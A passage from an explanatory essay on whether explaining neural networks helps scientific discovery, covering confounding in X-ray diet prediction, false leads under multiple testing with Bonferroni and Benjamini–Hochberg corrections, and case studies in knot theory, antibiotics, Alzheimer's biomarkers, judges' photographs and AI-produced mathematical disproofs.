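A small difference between clinics is enough to let a network predict from X-rays, better than chance, which patients avoid beans. Suppose 40% of patients at one clinic avoid beans and 20% at another do, and each clinic supplies half of the X-rays. A network that recognises only the clinic, and ranks everyone from the first clinic above everyone from the second, would have an AUC of 0.62. The researchers found almost exactly this AUC for beans, although their data may have contained other clues.

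The knee networks pass the first step of the procedure, because they predict diet from X-rays that weren't in their training data. They also seem to pass the second, since heat maps are easy to produce for any network. Most people would become suspicious at the third step, because the hypothesis would have to be that people who avoid beans have different knees. If the label had been a little-known disease instead of a food, a similar hypothesis might have sounded plausible.

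To test this hypothesis, researchers could measure the network's accuracy within each clinic and check how well clinic, age and sex predict diet without the X-rays. They could also test the network on X-rays from a clinic that supplied none of the training data.

### Counting false leads

Explanations are cheap to produce, so researchers can easily end up with far more hypotheses than real patterns. Suppose they write down 200 candidates, and 10 of them are real. They test each one on new data, accepting it if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5% of the time. Suppose too that the test has 80% *power*, meaning that it detects a real pattern 80% of the time. They should expect to accept

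- 10 × 0.80 = 8 real patterns
- 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false ones

More than half of the "confirmed" patterns are false, even though the researchers did every test correctly. There are several ways to improve on this:

| Procedure | Real patterns accepted | False patterns accepted | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 200 at the 5% level | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
| Test the survivors again on fresh data | 6.4 | 0.5 | 93% |
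| Test all 200 once at the 0.025% level | 1.9 | 0.05 | 98% |
| Use explanations to pick 20 candidates, 8 of them real, and test those at the 5% level | 6.4 | 0.6 | 91% |

The third row uses the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of accepting even one false pattern below about 5%, but with the same amount of data, power falls from 80% to about 20%. Researchers would need roughly 2.6 times as much data to restore it to 80%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is milder and limits the average share of false patterns among those accepted. To keep that share below 10%, researchers sort the 200 results from strongest to weakest and find the last one whose *p*-value (the probability of a result at least that strong by chance) is at most 0.10 × its rank / 200. They accept that result and all those ranked above it.

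As the last row shows, a good explanation can raise the share of real patterns among the candidates, though it doesn't make any single test more reliable. If the explanations were no better than a random choice, the 20 candidates would contain one real pattern on average, and the share of accepted patterns that were real would still be 46%.

Retesting works only with fresh data. If the researchers repeated the same tests on the same data, all 9.5 false patterns would pass again. Data also isn't fresh if it was used to train the model or to choose which explanations to pursue.

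Goodfire's researchers took seven measurements of fragment length in each of 354 regions, which gave them 2,478 candidates. If none of these had anything to do with Alzheimer's, about 124 would still pass a 5% test. The researchers kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training group of 81 people. This removes unstable candidates, but a difference that arose by chance among those 81 people will also appear in most resamplings of them. Results from the separate group of 25 people are therefore much better evidence than results from the selection procedure. The highest score in that group, 0.84, is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several combinations of measurements on the same 25 people.

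The mathematicians had much the same problem until they had a proof. The false conjecture about knots had survived tests on millions of examples.

### Was the explanation necessary?

In the knot project, the researchers needed a way to find the three important invariants, because an accuracy of 78% doesn't suggest a formula. But they could have found them without a neural network. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) divides the work into 11 steps and finds that machine learning mattered in only two. Davis argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because there were millions of examples and only a dozen inputs, three of them relevant. There are only 220 ways to choose three invariants out of 12, so the researchers could even have fitted a small model to every set of three and compared the results.

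Later work mostly supports Davis. *KAN* (2024) repeated the analysis with 17 invariants and a different type of network, and it suggests that many such discoveries may be possible on a laptop. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) searched more widely and found that the most interesting relations were between two individual invariants, which a simple search of pairs could find. That paper still calls the theorem about signature and slope perhaps the most impressive result in the field. A simpler method might have led to the same theorem, but nobody had found it that way.

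Davis accepts that the network contributed more in the project on permutations, where the inputs were huge graphs and the relation was complex. The attributions gave the mathematicians information they hadn't anticipated. Experts still had to design the network, choose which versions of the graph to try, and recognise that the extremal reflections were important.

Prediction can be enough for researchers who want one new antibiotic. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes how an earlier group trained a network on 2,335 compounds and used it to find halicin, an antibiotic unlike the known ones. The laboratory could test halicin without knowing why the network predicted it would work. Wong and colleagues wanted a *class* of antibiotics, so they needed to know which part of the molecule mattered. Chemists can then keep that part and change the rest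 to make the drug safer or more effective.

The study of judges depended most on explanation. The prediction alone showed that something in the photographs mattered, but neither a psychologist nor a court could do much with that finding until someone identified what mattered. Slides from a 2026 NBER conference on AI and economics argue more generally that people can communicate, teach and build on an interpretable insight, and can apply theories in new settings where an opaque model may fail. Ludwig and Mullainathan think their procedure would work on other complex data, such as satellite images and phone records.

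The case for explanation is weaker in the chess and Alzheimer's examples. Grandmasters already learn from chess programs by studying their moves, and the experiment didn't test whether puzzles chosen by concept teach them more than AlphaZero's games in general. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length to detect tumours, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's without Pleiades. Goodfire claims only that the explanation helped the team decide which of many possible signals to test first. If the signal turns out to be real, that can save years when each test requires new patients.

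In mathematics, AI has since made some of this work unnecessary. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Huang (2026), *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, then described a simple agent, built from a publicly available model, that produced a correct or essentially correct disproof in each of eight attempts. Mathematicians can check such an argument line by line without knowing anything about the network that wrote it. Scientists who study diseases or how judges decide cases can't settle a question by argument alone, so they still have to choose which hypotheses are worth an experiment.
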